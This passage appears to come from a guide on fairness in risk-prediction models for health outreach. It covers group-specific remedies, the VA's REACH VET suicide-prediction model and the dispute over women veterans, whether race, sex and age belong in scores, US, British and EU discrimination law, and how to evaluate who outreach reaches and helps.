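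In Johnson County, which had this problem, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a model with a constraint on missed cases and took the 500 people with the highest scores, but the gap was no smaller than with an ordinary model. Across the four programmes, Lamba and colleagues found that the same method reduced the gap only slightly in three and noticeably widened it in the fourth. They could still equalise sensitivity by applying group-specific thresholds to the constrained models' scores, but the result was no more accurate than applying such thresholds to an ordinary model. Some fairness software produces only a yes or no for each person, so the service would have to choose 600 of the 3,000 at random and discard most of the model's information about them.

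### A separate model for each group

Risk factors may differ between groups, and a single model learns mainly from the largest group. Developers can instead train a model on one group alone.

In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tried retraining the model for veterans involved in the criminal legal system. The statistical problem is the same as for a demographic group. REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores each month. In the months studied in 2021, about 42,500 of almost 7 million patients were in this group. About 176 of them attempted or died by suicide each month, roughly ten times the rate for all patients.

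The researchers compared a model trained on all patients with one trained only on legally involved veterans. Both flagged about 672 legally involved veterans a month, so the workload for staff was about the same.

| Legally involved veterans | Model trained on all patients | Model trained on this group |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 11.7% (10.7–12.9%) | 12.4% (11.3–13.5%) |
| Share of cases missed | 55.1% (51.8–58.3%) | 52.7% (49.4–56.0%) |

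The retrained model found about five more cases a month, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding four factors that clinicians considered important for these veterans, including family discord and severe pain, gave a positive predictive value of 12.1%, slightly worse than retraining alone.

Even this small gain is probably an overestimate. The researchers tested each model on the same data they had used to train it, which inflates measured performance more for a model with few cases than for one with many. The programme's model has about 60 inputs. The group's own model had about three cases for each input, compared with about 45 for the model for all patients. On new patients, the retrained model might do no better or even worse.

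The Californian study supports the same conclusion. Reeves and colleagues also trained separate models for each racial or ethnic group, which made sensitivity much more equal. But the AUC for Black patients fell by 0.04 to 0.07 in all four types of model, while for White patients it barely changed. Splitting the data left the model for Black patients with few suicides to learn from. The estimates for Black patients are uncertain, but if a joint model serves a group badly because the group is small, that group will usually have too few cases for a model of its own.

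A less drastic option is to train many models on everyone and choose the one that performs best for each group. In Johnson County, this was less reliable for Hispanic people than correcting a single model. The model that performs best on a small group tends to have done well partly by luck, so researchers overestimate its PPV, give the group too few places, and find fewer people in need than expected. The method became as reliable as correcting a single model when the researchers resampled the data so that Hispanic people made up more than 20% of the population.

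Choosing a separate model for each group also did little to narrow the gaps. When Lamba and colleagues combined the models chosen for each group under a single threshold, neither fairness nor accuracy improved over the original models. They saw an improvement only when they divided the places by group. In a housing inspection programme with just 4,593 properties, training separate models considerably reduced accuracy and reversed the gap.

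### The smallest gap or the best result for the worst-off group

Developers who have trained several models can also pick the fairest one. In Johnson County, this greatly reduced accuracy and still left sensitivity 27% higher for white people, because none of the models was both accurate and fair. The choice depends on how developers define "fairest".

*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (Pandey, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the 2016 records of 4,276,403 veterans to predict who would become homeless for the first time in 2017. About 1.2% did. The researchers compared a random forest with two language models, ModernBERT and the larger Llama-3.1-8B, which read a written summary of each veteran's record. They measured performance by AUPRC, which is roughly the average PPV as the list grows.

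| Predicting homelessness within 12 months | AUPRC, all veterans | Largest gap between racial groups | Lowest AUPRC in any racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.39% | 5.92 points | 5.06% |
| ModernBERT | 6.29% | 9.24 points | 4.18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.66% | 5.58 points | 2.47% |

Llama had the smallest gap, but the random forest's worst result for any racial group was twice as good as Llama's. Llama's best result was about 8%, compared with about 11% for the random forest. Llama's gap was smaller because it did worse for both the groups it served best and the groups it served worst.

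The random forest is the better choice for outreach. Its gap between groups is only a third of a point wider, and its predictions are much more accurate for veterans in the worst-served group. A developer who compared only the gaps would have chosen the model that was worse for every group. Looking only at the worst-off group can hide a wide gap, as can a minimum sensitivity, so an audit should report both the gap and the results for the worst-off group.

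The results for American Indian, Asian and Native Hawaiian veterans are based on few cases and have wide intervals. AUPRC depends on the base rate, so the lowest value may partly reflect a low rate of homelessness. The difference between the random forest's gap and Llama's is too small to mean much. Pandey and colleagues found that no model was fairest for every characteristic and prediction period.

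### Better information about the people the model serves badly

Collecting better data takes the most effort, but it is the only one of these remedies that can improve how the model ranks people within a group. Suppose the invented service adds a short questionnaire, which raises the number of people heading for a crisis among the 120 it calls in B from 60 to 90. Sensitivity in B rises from 15% to 22.5% before any places move between groups. If 40% of people at the margin in both groups are still heading for a crisis, moving 50 places from A to B then brings sensitivity to 27.5% in each, and the list includes 330 people heading for a crisis instead of 300. Group A also loses fewer places than it would under a correction alone.

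The homelessness study shows that new information can matter more than a new type of model. An XGBoost model that used demographic details, diagnoses and use of services had a 12-month AUPRC of 5.43%. Adding social and behavioural factors, such as problems with housing, money or violence, raised it by 1.29 percentage points (nearly a quarter) to 6.72%, while the best 12-month models of each type differed by less than one percentage point.

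Better predictions overall don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026), a paper from outside mental health, describes a new way to identify medically frail adults on Medicaid. It shows that an improvement can help some groups more than others.

| Sensitivity | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Gap with White enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.1% | 53.4% | – |
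| American Indian and Alaska Native | 27.5% | 47.1% | From 11.6 to 6.3 points |
| Black | 26.2% | 41.9% | From 12.8 to 11.5 points |
| Hispanic | About 29% | About 43% | From 10.2 to 10.4 points |

Sensitivity rose by at least 14 points in every group, but the gap for Hispanic people did not narrow. The algorithm now finds about one and a half times as many frail Hispanic people as before, an improvement that a service looking only at gaps would miss. The sensitivity figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from flagging more people. Where a gap remains, the service can still move places between groups, starting from a better list.

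Before paying for new data, a service needs to know what is wrong with the data it has. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a tool that checks a dataset for three problems: too few records from a group, a group whose outcomes are harder to learn, and labels that are less accurate for one group. The researchers found all three in a large US health survey widely used to train models. More records would help with the first problem, and better questions might help with the second, but neither would correct the labels.

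New information can also widen a gap if some groups supply less of it. People who distrust the service may leave a questionnaire blank, and people who rarely attend may never see it. A service can reduce this risk by asking the questions at every contact, offering them by phone and in several languages, and checking response rates by group before it retrains the model.

Sensitivity is measured against the outcome label, so every correction that equalises it is affected by errors in that label, such as the undercount in group D in the earlier example. A service that improves its label therefore needs to recalculate how many places each group gets, because last year's numbers were based on the old label.

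## Whether race, sex and age should be used in the score

Group-specific thresholds use a person's race, sex or age after the model has calculated a score. Developers can also put these characteristics into the score itself, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) did with REACH VET, its suicide-prevention model. In 2024 advocates and journalists objected that the model favoured White men, and in 2025 the department replaced it with a version that leaves out race and ethnicity. The argument was mostly about the model's inputs, because the public had few figures on how well it worked for each group.

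### How REACH VET chooses veterans

McCarthy, one of the VA researchers behind the programme, explains in his presentation *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that his team first fitted a regression with 381 variables. They used the records of every patient who died by suicide between 2009 and 2011, together with 1% of those who survived each month. The model had too many variables to run easily every month. Kessler, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Developing a practical suicide risk prediction model for targeting high-risk patients*, found that a penalised regression with 61 variables was about as sensitive at the thresholds the department cared about. A penalised regression adds a penalty for every input, so an input that adds little to overall accuracy drops out.

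According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, the 61 variables included recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions, the number of recent emergency visits, and diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder. They also included demographic variables, which later caused problems.

The model has run every month since 2017. It lists the patients with the top 0.1% of scores at each VA facility, about 6,700 people a month nationally. A coordinator at the facility passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the veteran's care and gets in touch.

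Each facility has its own list, so a veteran's chance of a call depends partly on where they are treated. Suppose two hospitals have 40,000 patients each, so each lists 40. If one treats many more people at high risk, the veteran ranked 41st there gets no call, even if their risk is higher than that of the veteran ranked 20th at the other. The programme therefore uses group-specific thresholds, with hospitals as the groups. This is easy to defend because each hospital's staff can make only so many calls, but it means the programme has never had a single national standard of risk.

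### Why the list misses 98% of suicides

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the original model to data from five months of 2018 and counted outcomes in the 30 days after each run. They placed about 6.28 million patients in a single ranking.

| Average month | Death by suicide | Suicide attempt or death |
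|---|---|---|
| Cases among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among the 6,276 people flagged | 3.4 | 325 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases missed | 98.1% | 85.5% |

The flagged veterans died by suicide at about 19 times the average rate. A random list of the same length would have included about one death every six months. But when a list covers only 0.1% of patients, even a rate 19 times the average gives a sensitivity of just 1.9%. For a list this short to include half of the deaths, the patients on it would need a suicide rate 500 times the average.

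The list's length also limits PPV. With 179 deaths and 6,300 places, even a perfect model would have a PPV just under 3%, so a PPV of 0.05% should be compared with 3% rather than 100%. The length doesn't limit sensitivity, because all 179 patients who died would have fit on the list. The model missed most of them because their records looked much like those of millions of other patients.

A longer list would include more of the patients who die by suicide. In Kessler and colleagues' data, the best method they tested put 10.7% of suicides in the top 1% of scores and 28.1% in the top 5%. But 5% of VA patients is more than 300,000 people, too many for coordinators to call each month. Other ways of finding people at risk also miss most of them. McCarthy notes that 72% of suicides were among patients who had answered no to a standard question about suicidal thoughts.

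The model can score only people who use VA health care. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025), about 60% of veterans who died by suicide had received no VA care in the two years before. Together with the 2018 figures, this means a given month's list would include fewer than 1% of all veterans who die by suicide.

Some of the flagged veterans may have survived because of the programme, which would make the model look worse than it is. Harris and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since an evaluation linked the programme to 5% fewer documented attempts and no change in deaths.

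So few flagged veterans die by suicide that it is very hard to use deaths to check the original model for bias. At the 2018 rate, about 41 would die each year. Women are about 8.5% of VA patients, so even if they died as often as men, only three or four of the 41 would be women. If the list missed every woman who died in a given year, the results would look much the same as if the model worked equally well for both sexes. An audit has to use suicide attempts, or check calibration across many more patients than the list includes.

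### The dispute over women veterans

In a March 2024 report on women veterans, the membership organisation Disabled American Veterans (DAV) described military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) as an independent risk factor for suicide in both men and women. It recommended that the department consider refining its algorithms to reflect lifetime trauma, including violence by a partner. In a presentation on the report, DAV (2024) said that the model "uses male veterans as its baseline".

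Two months later, The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom that covers women's issues, published an investigation. *Artificial Intelligence* reported that, according to department documents, the model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" and had no such term for any group of women. It had no variable for sexual trauma or partner violence. The Markup's version, *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, adds that the model also left out sexual orientation and gender identity, although the department's own researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

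Matthew Miller, then the department's head of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that his team had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and had left it out because it was not among the most powerful predictors. Being a man, and especially a White man, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors known to affect women. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide in men but not in women. *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, published by Government Executive in October 2024, quotes an official who said that the model prioritised only the people at highest risk, but conceded that "being male does have a positive value". The department said that it had tested the model to make sure it estimated risk fairly across demographic groups. But it had declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans flagged, so outsiders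 could not see how many of them were women.

The department was right about the term for men. Men die by suicide more often than women, and in an ordinary logistic regression, a variable for sex makes the average predicted risk match the observed rate for each sex in the training data. Without that variable, the model would, if anything, overstate women's risk on average. Penalizing the coefficients makes the match less exact, but the same reasoning applies.

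The critics had the stronger argument about the missing variables. A variable for sex sets the average risk for women but does not help identify which women are in danger. That requires variables that distinguish among women, and the method of choosing variables was poorly suited to finding them. Because women are fewer than one in ten patients, a variable that greatly improved predictions for them would add little to overall accuracy, so the penalty could easily remove it. Women's scores would then cluster around their average and few would reach the top 0.1%, as happened to group F in the earlier example of two groups with equal need. The claim that divorce did not matter for women is also less certain, because there were so few women among the deaths from 2009 to 2011 that the model could have missed a real effect.

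Under-recording makes sexual trauma look less important to suicide risk than it is. DAV cites a study of women who had served since 2001 and used reproductive health care, in which 68.7% reported military sexual trauma and 30.8% of those had a negative screen in their clinical record. If trauma doubled the risk of suicide, 600 of 1,000 women had experienced it, and the records missed 31% of them, the women with a recorded history would appear to have only about 1.5 times the risk of the others. A DAV official told Government Executive that the department was treating a variable as unimportant because many people had not felt able to report it.

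The variable would have helped men too. About one in three women and one in 50 men in VA care tell their provider they experienced military sexual trauma. With roughly 650,000 women and seven million men in care, that is about 217,000 women and 140,000 men, so about two in five of those who report it are men.

In *The Year of AI*, an editorial in Federal Practitioner, Geppert (2024) reports that VA experts disputed the claims of bias, and argues that the model should be improved and kept.

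### What the 2025 version changed

The department began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, a Military.com article, reports that the new model includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity. The department had also been considering conditions such as pregnancy, endometriosis and ovarian cysts.

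The new model is much larger. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk*, a summary of the 2026 paper in BMJ Mental Health, describes an ensemble (a combination of several models) trained on more than seven million veterans observed between 2016 and 2019. The ensemble uses 650 clinical, demographic and area-level predictors that change over time. The summary reports that it identified cases better and performed equitably across demographic groups.

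Adding sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors gives the model information about individuals, which can improve how it ranks women against one another. Removing race gives the model less information, and the effect on the list depends on the other 650 predictors.

### What happens when developers remove an input

Suppose the invented service's only data about people is their group. If the developers remove it, everyone gets a score of 12%, the overall average, which is too high for group A and too low for group B.

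Suppose the service also knows where people live. One area has 400 members of A and 1,600 of B, and the other has 7,600 of A and 400 of B. A model that uses area but not group estimates an 18% risk for everyone in the first area and a 10.5% risk for everyone in the second.

| What the model uses | Average predicted risk in A | Average predicted risk in B |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 10% | 20% |
| Neither group nor area | 12% | 12% |
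| Area only | 10.9% | 16.5% |

Area reproduces more than half of the group variable's effect. If the two areas were completely segregated, it would reproduce all of it, and removing the group variable would change nothing. Using area as a proxy also misestimates some people's risk. The 400 members of B who live in the mostly A area have an average risk of 20%, but they get a score of 10.5% because their neighbours' risk is low.

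REACH VET shows how well other variables can stand in for a missing one. The original model had no input for involvement with the criminal courts or prisons. Yet Harris and colleagues found that veterans with such involvement, who were 0.8% of patients, made up 11.8% of those flagged. The model flagged about 1.5% of these veterans, compared with 0.09% of other patients. Their diagnoses, past attempts and emergency visits had presumably already raised their scores. When Meerwijk and colleagues added a variable for legal involvement, the model predicted no better or worse.

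In studies of other medical models, the remaining inputs have sometimes made up for the removal of race and sometimes not. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance* removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps decide how often to screen women. The original model had been accurate on average for both Asian and Black women. The new version predicted 28% more advanced cancers than occurred among Asian women and 39% fewer among Black women. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model had rated 75.3% as intermediate or high risk, and the new one rated only 47.5% that way. Here the remaining inputs did little to make up for the removal, and Black women were harmed most.

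In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, by contrast, adding race and ethnicity did not improve calibration or the AUC, which stayed at 0.74. This study is the closest of these to mental health outreach, and it gives developers no statistical reason to include race.

Adding race to a model can also make it miss more Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions from emergency department* compared two versions of a model, with AUCs of 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. Adding race lowered sensitivity from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients, and left it about the same for White patients. The published figures imply that about 28% of Black patients and 44% of White patients were admitted, and the model with race lowered Black patients' scores to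 reflect that difference. The lower scores are accurate if Black patients were admitted less often because they were less ill, but if doctors were more reluctant to admit them, including race led the model to repeat that pattern.

Removing race from a model can help or harm the same group, depending on how the score is used. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer Screening Eligibility* explains that taking race out of a model of lung cancer risk makes fewer African Americans eligible for screening, while taking it out of a model of life expectancy makes more of them eligible. This is because people qualify for screening based on a high risk of cancer, but a high risk of dying from something else counts against them. The same problem arises with dropout models in an outreach service, where a high score can bring extra help or a later place in the queue.

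White patients' scores barely change in most of these comparisons. When most of the training data come from one group, the model's average is already close to that group's, so leaving race out causes errors for the other groups.

### Arguments for and against a race variable

The case for including race is that the people at highest risk should get the calls, and a score that ignores a real difference in risk sends some calls to the wrong people. As the breast cancer model shows, leaving race out can hurt some groups. American Indian patients in some US health systems, for example, seem to have a high suicide rate that their records explain poorly, and they could lose places in an outreach program if developers removed race on principle.

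Including race also lets developers correct the average predicted risk for a group without reworking the rest of the model. In a logistic regression, a simple race term works much like the group-specific thresholds described earlier. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* found that adding a race term left the overall AUC at 0.75 and made it more even across groups, partly because it fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for Black patients. More elaborate uses of race are riskier. In the same study, letting the effect of every other input vary by race, or training a separate model for each race, lowered the AUC for all groups, and most for minorities.

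The strongest argument against including race is that the model can learn errors in the outcome label as if they were differences in risk. If two groups had the same true suicide rate, but officials recorded every suicide in one and only 70% in the other, a model with a race variable would learn to score the second group about 30% lower. An audit using the same records would not detect the error. This is a realistic worry for REACH VET because, as described earlier, officials are more likely to leave Black people's possible suicides undetermined. The original model's extra weight for White men may have reflected a real difference in risk, a difference in how officials classify deaths, or some of each. A model without race can still learn part of the error through inputs that correlate with race, but the effect on scores is likely to be smaller.

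There are also reasons to leave race out of the score that have nothing to do with accuracy. Race is a crude summary of things that affect people's lives, such as poverty, discrimination and distance from a clinic, and a service can often measure those directly. Two veterans whose records differ only in race would get different scores, which is hard to explain to the one who isn't called. Race is also often missing or wrong in the records, which is as much a problem for using it in the score as for setting a separate threshold for each group.

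For most outreach services, it is sensible to start by leaving race out of the score, adding direct measures of need, and checking the results by race. The developer should train the model with and without race on the same data, then compare how many people in need each version would find in each group and how well each is calibrated near the threshold. If the two versions select nearly the same people, there is no reason to keep race. If leaving race out makes the model underestimate a group's risk, the developer should first look for the missing information and add race only as a last resort. Whether the law allows the use of race depends on the country and on who runs the service.

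### Why sex and age are usually treated differently

Few people object to using age in a risk score, and using sex is contentious mainly when the score seems to favour men. Statistics alone can't explain why using race is more contentious. In the seven health systems described earlier, men's recorded suicide rate after a visit was about 2.4 times women's, but the White rate was almost five times the Black rate. If a large recorded difference were enough to justify an input, the case for using race would be stronger than the case for using sex.

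One reason to use sex and age in the score is that they affect what other inputs mean. Pregnancy and menopause are relevant to suicide risk, as is a prescription that is routine at 75 but unusual at 25. Records of sex and age are also nearly complete. Age has a further advantage because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age group. Someone with a low priority at 30 may have a high one at 70, so an age variable need not favour anybody over a lifetime.

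Excluding sex from a score can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a court using a score that leaves out sex would treat women as more dangerous than they are.

The label still needs the same scrutiny for sex and age. REACH VET gave men points because it was trained to predict deaths, whereas women attempted suicide more often in the seven health systems. In Harris and colleagues' data, attempts and deaths combined were more than twelve times as common as deaths alone. If women veterans also attempt suicide more often than men, a model trained on the combined outcome would probably give men fewer points or none, even if nobody decided to remove sex from the score. Developers who want a list that serves women better should consider which outcome to predict before they argue about the inputs. For age, the concern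 is that older veterans' self-harm may be under-recorded, as described earlier.

### US law

Most discrimination law predates the common use of risk scores, so lawyers apply general rules to them and much remains untested. A service should take legal advice on its own model.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". From May 2025, the rule required health systems that receive HHS money to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The rule does not forbid the inputs. Both duties still apply to a health system whose model drops race but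 keeps sex and age. A search for race inputs would miss a model like the medical cost software described earlier, which had none, but the general ban on discriminating through a tool would still apply.

The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions. That probably includes a list that clinicians review, but it is less clear whether it includes a list that only triggers appointment reminders. Enforcement is also uncertain. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without unequal intent, which is the usual complaint about a model that doesn't use race. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. HHS can also amend the rule, so a service should check the current text.

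The HHS rule does not bind the VA, which is a separate department. Biden administration guidance required federal agencies to identify AI that affected people's rights or safety, assess its impact and test it in real conditions. The VA put all its suicide-prevention tools in that category, according to Nextgov/FCW. President Trump rescinded the guidance, but an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office still requires minimum risk practices for AI with significant effects.

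The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits all public bodies, including the VA, state hospitals and counties. Courts apply their strictest test to the use of race, which must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Using sex requires an "exceedingly persuasive justification", and using age requires only a rational basis. Federal civil rights law applies the same test for race to private health systems that take federal money.

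Setting different thresholds by race is the legally riskiest remedy for a US service. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions, partly because places are limited and an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. An outreach list with 600 places is limited in the same way. Including race as a variable in the score is also a racial classification, and it is unsettled whether making the score more accurate would be enough to justify it legally. Lawsuits over a 2021 New York State policy could have tested this. The policy told clinicians to treat being non-White or Hispanic as a risk factor when rationing COVID-19 drugs. Federal courts dismissed the lawsuits because the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them, without ruling on the policy itself.

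A service has more freedom if it uses race only to check its results. If it measures sensitivity by race and finds that one group is badly served, it can add a questionnaire, change the outcome label or expand the programme for everyone, because none of these steps sorts individuals by race. Choosing between two race-blind models because one has a smaller racial gap is probably lawful too, though this is less certain. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy that its opponents said was meant to change the racial mix, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

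### British and European law

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats age differently from race and sex. Treating someone less favourably because of their race or sex is direct discrimination, which is unlawful even if the service has a good reason, apart from specific exceptions such as some single-sex services. Treating an adult less favourably because of age is lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The table compares these rules with the others for services.

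| | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public bodies | Compelling interest, narrowly tailored | Exceedingly persuasive justification | Rational basis |
| Great Britain | No general justification for direct discrimination | No general justification, some exceptions | Lawful if proportionate |
| EU directives | No general justification for direct discrimination | Barred, but physical differences can justify different health care | No EU-wide directive outside employment |

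British law is unsettled on whether using race, sex or age in a risk score counts as less favourable treatment. A man who misses a call because the score gives women extra points seems to have a claim. The service could answer that his circumstances were materially different because his risk was lower, but it is unclear whether a court would accept a group average as proof of that. The most promising defence of group-specific thresholds is the Equality Act's provision on positive action, which permits proportionate steps to help people who share a protected characteristic and have different needs, suffer a disadvantage or take part less often. An NHS trust that held extra outreach places for a group that rarely reaches therapy could rely on this provision if it had evidence of the need and reviewed the arrangement. A fixed quota without such evidence would be much harder to defend.

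A model with no race or sex variable can still discriminate indirectly if it puts one group at a disadvantage and the service can't justify that as proportionate. British public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. An NHS trust that bought a targeting model and never asked for results by group would be in a similar position. Data protection law specifically allows organisations to use ethnicity data to monitor equality, but this permission doesn't cover decisions about particular people. A trust that wanted ethnicity in the score would therefore need another legal basis.

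The EU's AI Act does not ban race, sex or age as inputs to a health risk score. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps to correct them. It also allows them, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. In countries where health services don't normally record ethnicity, a provider may have no other way to audit by ethnic group.

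Whether an outreach model is high-risk depends on its use. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care, and systems for triaging emergency patients. A model that decides who gets a scarce therapy place fits the first description fairly well. A model that only prompts an extra phone call is less clear, though it may be high-risk anyway if it counts as a medical device. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers need to check which dates now apply. Older EU and national laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

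## Checking who is reached and helped once outreach begins

An outreach program can list the same share of people in need from every group and still help one group twice as much as another. After the model flags someone, staff have to find them, the person has to accept the offer, and the care has to work. A group can fall behind at any of these steps, and an audit of the model does not measure them.

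### From the list to a result

An outreach service can count people at four stages: flagged by the model, contacted (staff spoke to them), engaged (they started care) and helped (they did better than they would have without outreach). The table shows these stages for the people heading for a crisis in the invented service, after it has moved places between groups to equalise sensitivity. In this example, staff contact 80% of the correctly flagged people in A and 50% in B, half of those contacted in A and 40% in B start care, and care prevents a quarter of the crises among those who start it.

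| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People heading for a crisis | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged | 200 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| Contacted | 160 (20%) | 50 (12.5%) |
| Engaged | 80 (10%) | 20 (5%) |
| Helped (crisis prevented) | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) |

The percentages are shares of everyone in the group who is heading for a crisis. If the service calculated take-up only among the people it reached, take-up would be 50% in A and 40% in B, a modest gap that would not reflect everyone in B who never answered.

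Contact accounts for more of the gap than take-up. If staff reached 80% of the flagged people in B, 32 people, or 8% of those in need, would take up care instead of 20. If half of those reached also took up care, B would rise to 10%, level with A.

The service could also try to close the gap by changing the list again. It would have to call 300 people from each group to engage the same share of people in need in both, 7.5%, assuming half of those flagged are still heading for a crisis. The total engaged would then fall from 100 people to 90. Reaching more of the people already flagged in B would raise the total to 112 without reducing the number engaged in A. This might only require evening calls, a text message first, or a caller who speaks the person's language.

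### How outreach distorts its own evaluation

When an outreach call prevents a crisis, the model's prediction looks like a false alarm in the records, just as a prediction of violence does when ward staff prevent an assault. An audit that uses data collected after outreach begins can therefore make the model look less accurate for the group that outreach helps most.

Suppose a much more effective programme prevented half of the crises among the people it called in A and none among those it called in B. Of the 800 people in A who were heading for a crisis, 700 would still have one, and 100 of those would be on the list. Measured sensitivity would fall from 25% to 14% in A and stay at 25% in B. An auditor might conclude that the model had become worse at identifying people at risk in A, and move outreach places from B to A. A model retrained on the same data would learn that people like those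 flagged in A are at low risk.

Comparing people who answered the phone with people who didn't is also misleading. *From prediction to practice* tested reminder calls to patients whom a model had marked as likely to miss an MRI scan. The 274 patients whom staff called missed 21.9% of their appointments, and a comparison group of 460 missed 22.0%, so the calls made no detectable difference. Yet among the patients called, the 158 who answered missed 18.4% and the rest missed 26.7%, probably because people who answer the phone are more likely to turn up anyway.

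An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares everyone assigned to outreach with everyone assigned to a comparison group, whether or not staff reached them. This matters for fairness because evaluators would otherwise judge a group that staff rarely reach by its few members who answered.

### REACH VET: more contact, no detected change in deaths

REACH VET, the US veterans' programme that flags the patients with the highest predicted suicide risk at each facility, has the longest record of results. Coordinators have a week to pass each new name to clinicians, who have another week to act on it. A dashboard records whether they did. The table combines figures from McCarthy's presentation, and its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

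| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged veterans whom staff tried to contact | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |
| Flagged veterans whom staff reached | 32% | 61% | 88% |

In the first month, staff reached a third of the veterans on the list, so most would have gone without a conversation even if the list had been perfectly fair. None of these figures is broken down by sex, race or age. The VA could probably produce that breakdown, since it records the outreach steps in the same health records that hold veterans' demographic details. *Mental health follow-up and treatment engagement following suicide risk screening* (Bahraini, Reis and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar breakdown for the VA's separate screening programme. In 2019, women were about 5% more likely than men to receive mental health follow-up. Compared with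 White veterans, Black veterans were about 7% more likely to receive it, and American Indian, Alaska Native and Asian veterans were about 6% less likely.

Outreach may add little for people who are already in care. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, counted 351,234 times that the model flagged a veteran between February 2017 and June 2021. In 72% of these cases, the model had flagged the veteran before. It had flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. Officials at all seven facilities the auditors interviewed said most flagged veterans were already in care. One official thought the programme helped patients most when they came to hospital often but had no contact with mental health staff, such as those newly diagnosed with cancer. The VA told the auditors that it wanted to direct outreach towards high-risk veterans who were drifting away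 from treatment. That would be a better use of calls, and it would probably favour groups that tend to leave care early.

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, estimated the programme's effect from records of 173,313 veterans. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the benefit, because veterans often enter the top 0.1% just after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would have improved without a call. They therefore used a *triple difference*. They measured how outcomes changed from the six months before a veteran was flagged to the six months after, and compared this with the change among veterans just below the cut-off. Then they ran the same comparison on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the result.

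| Change in the share of veterans with a documented suicide attempt | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The programme is therefore linked to a fall of about 2 percentage points, or 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6) after adjusting for age and sex. The adjustment changed the estimate a lot even though age and sex differed little between the groups, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Clinicians who watch a patient closely may also record more of the patient's attempts, in which case the true fall would be larger.

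Flagged veterans also completed more appointments, about one extra for every three veterans over six months. They had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Those without a recent safety plan (a written plan for coping with a suicidal crisis) were 8 percentage points more likely to get one. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not detectably change.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the analysis to 266,246 observations, followed veterans for up to two years and found no clear drop in suicide deaths. The hazard ratio for suicide, which is below 1 if the programme is linked to fewer deaths, was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at one year and 0.92 at two years. The interval for one year runs from 0.94 to 1.67, so the data are consistent with slightly fewer deaths or many more. Dent and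 colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% difference in suicide over a year would take about 1.4 million patients.

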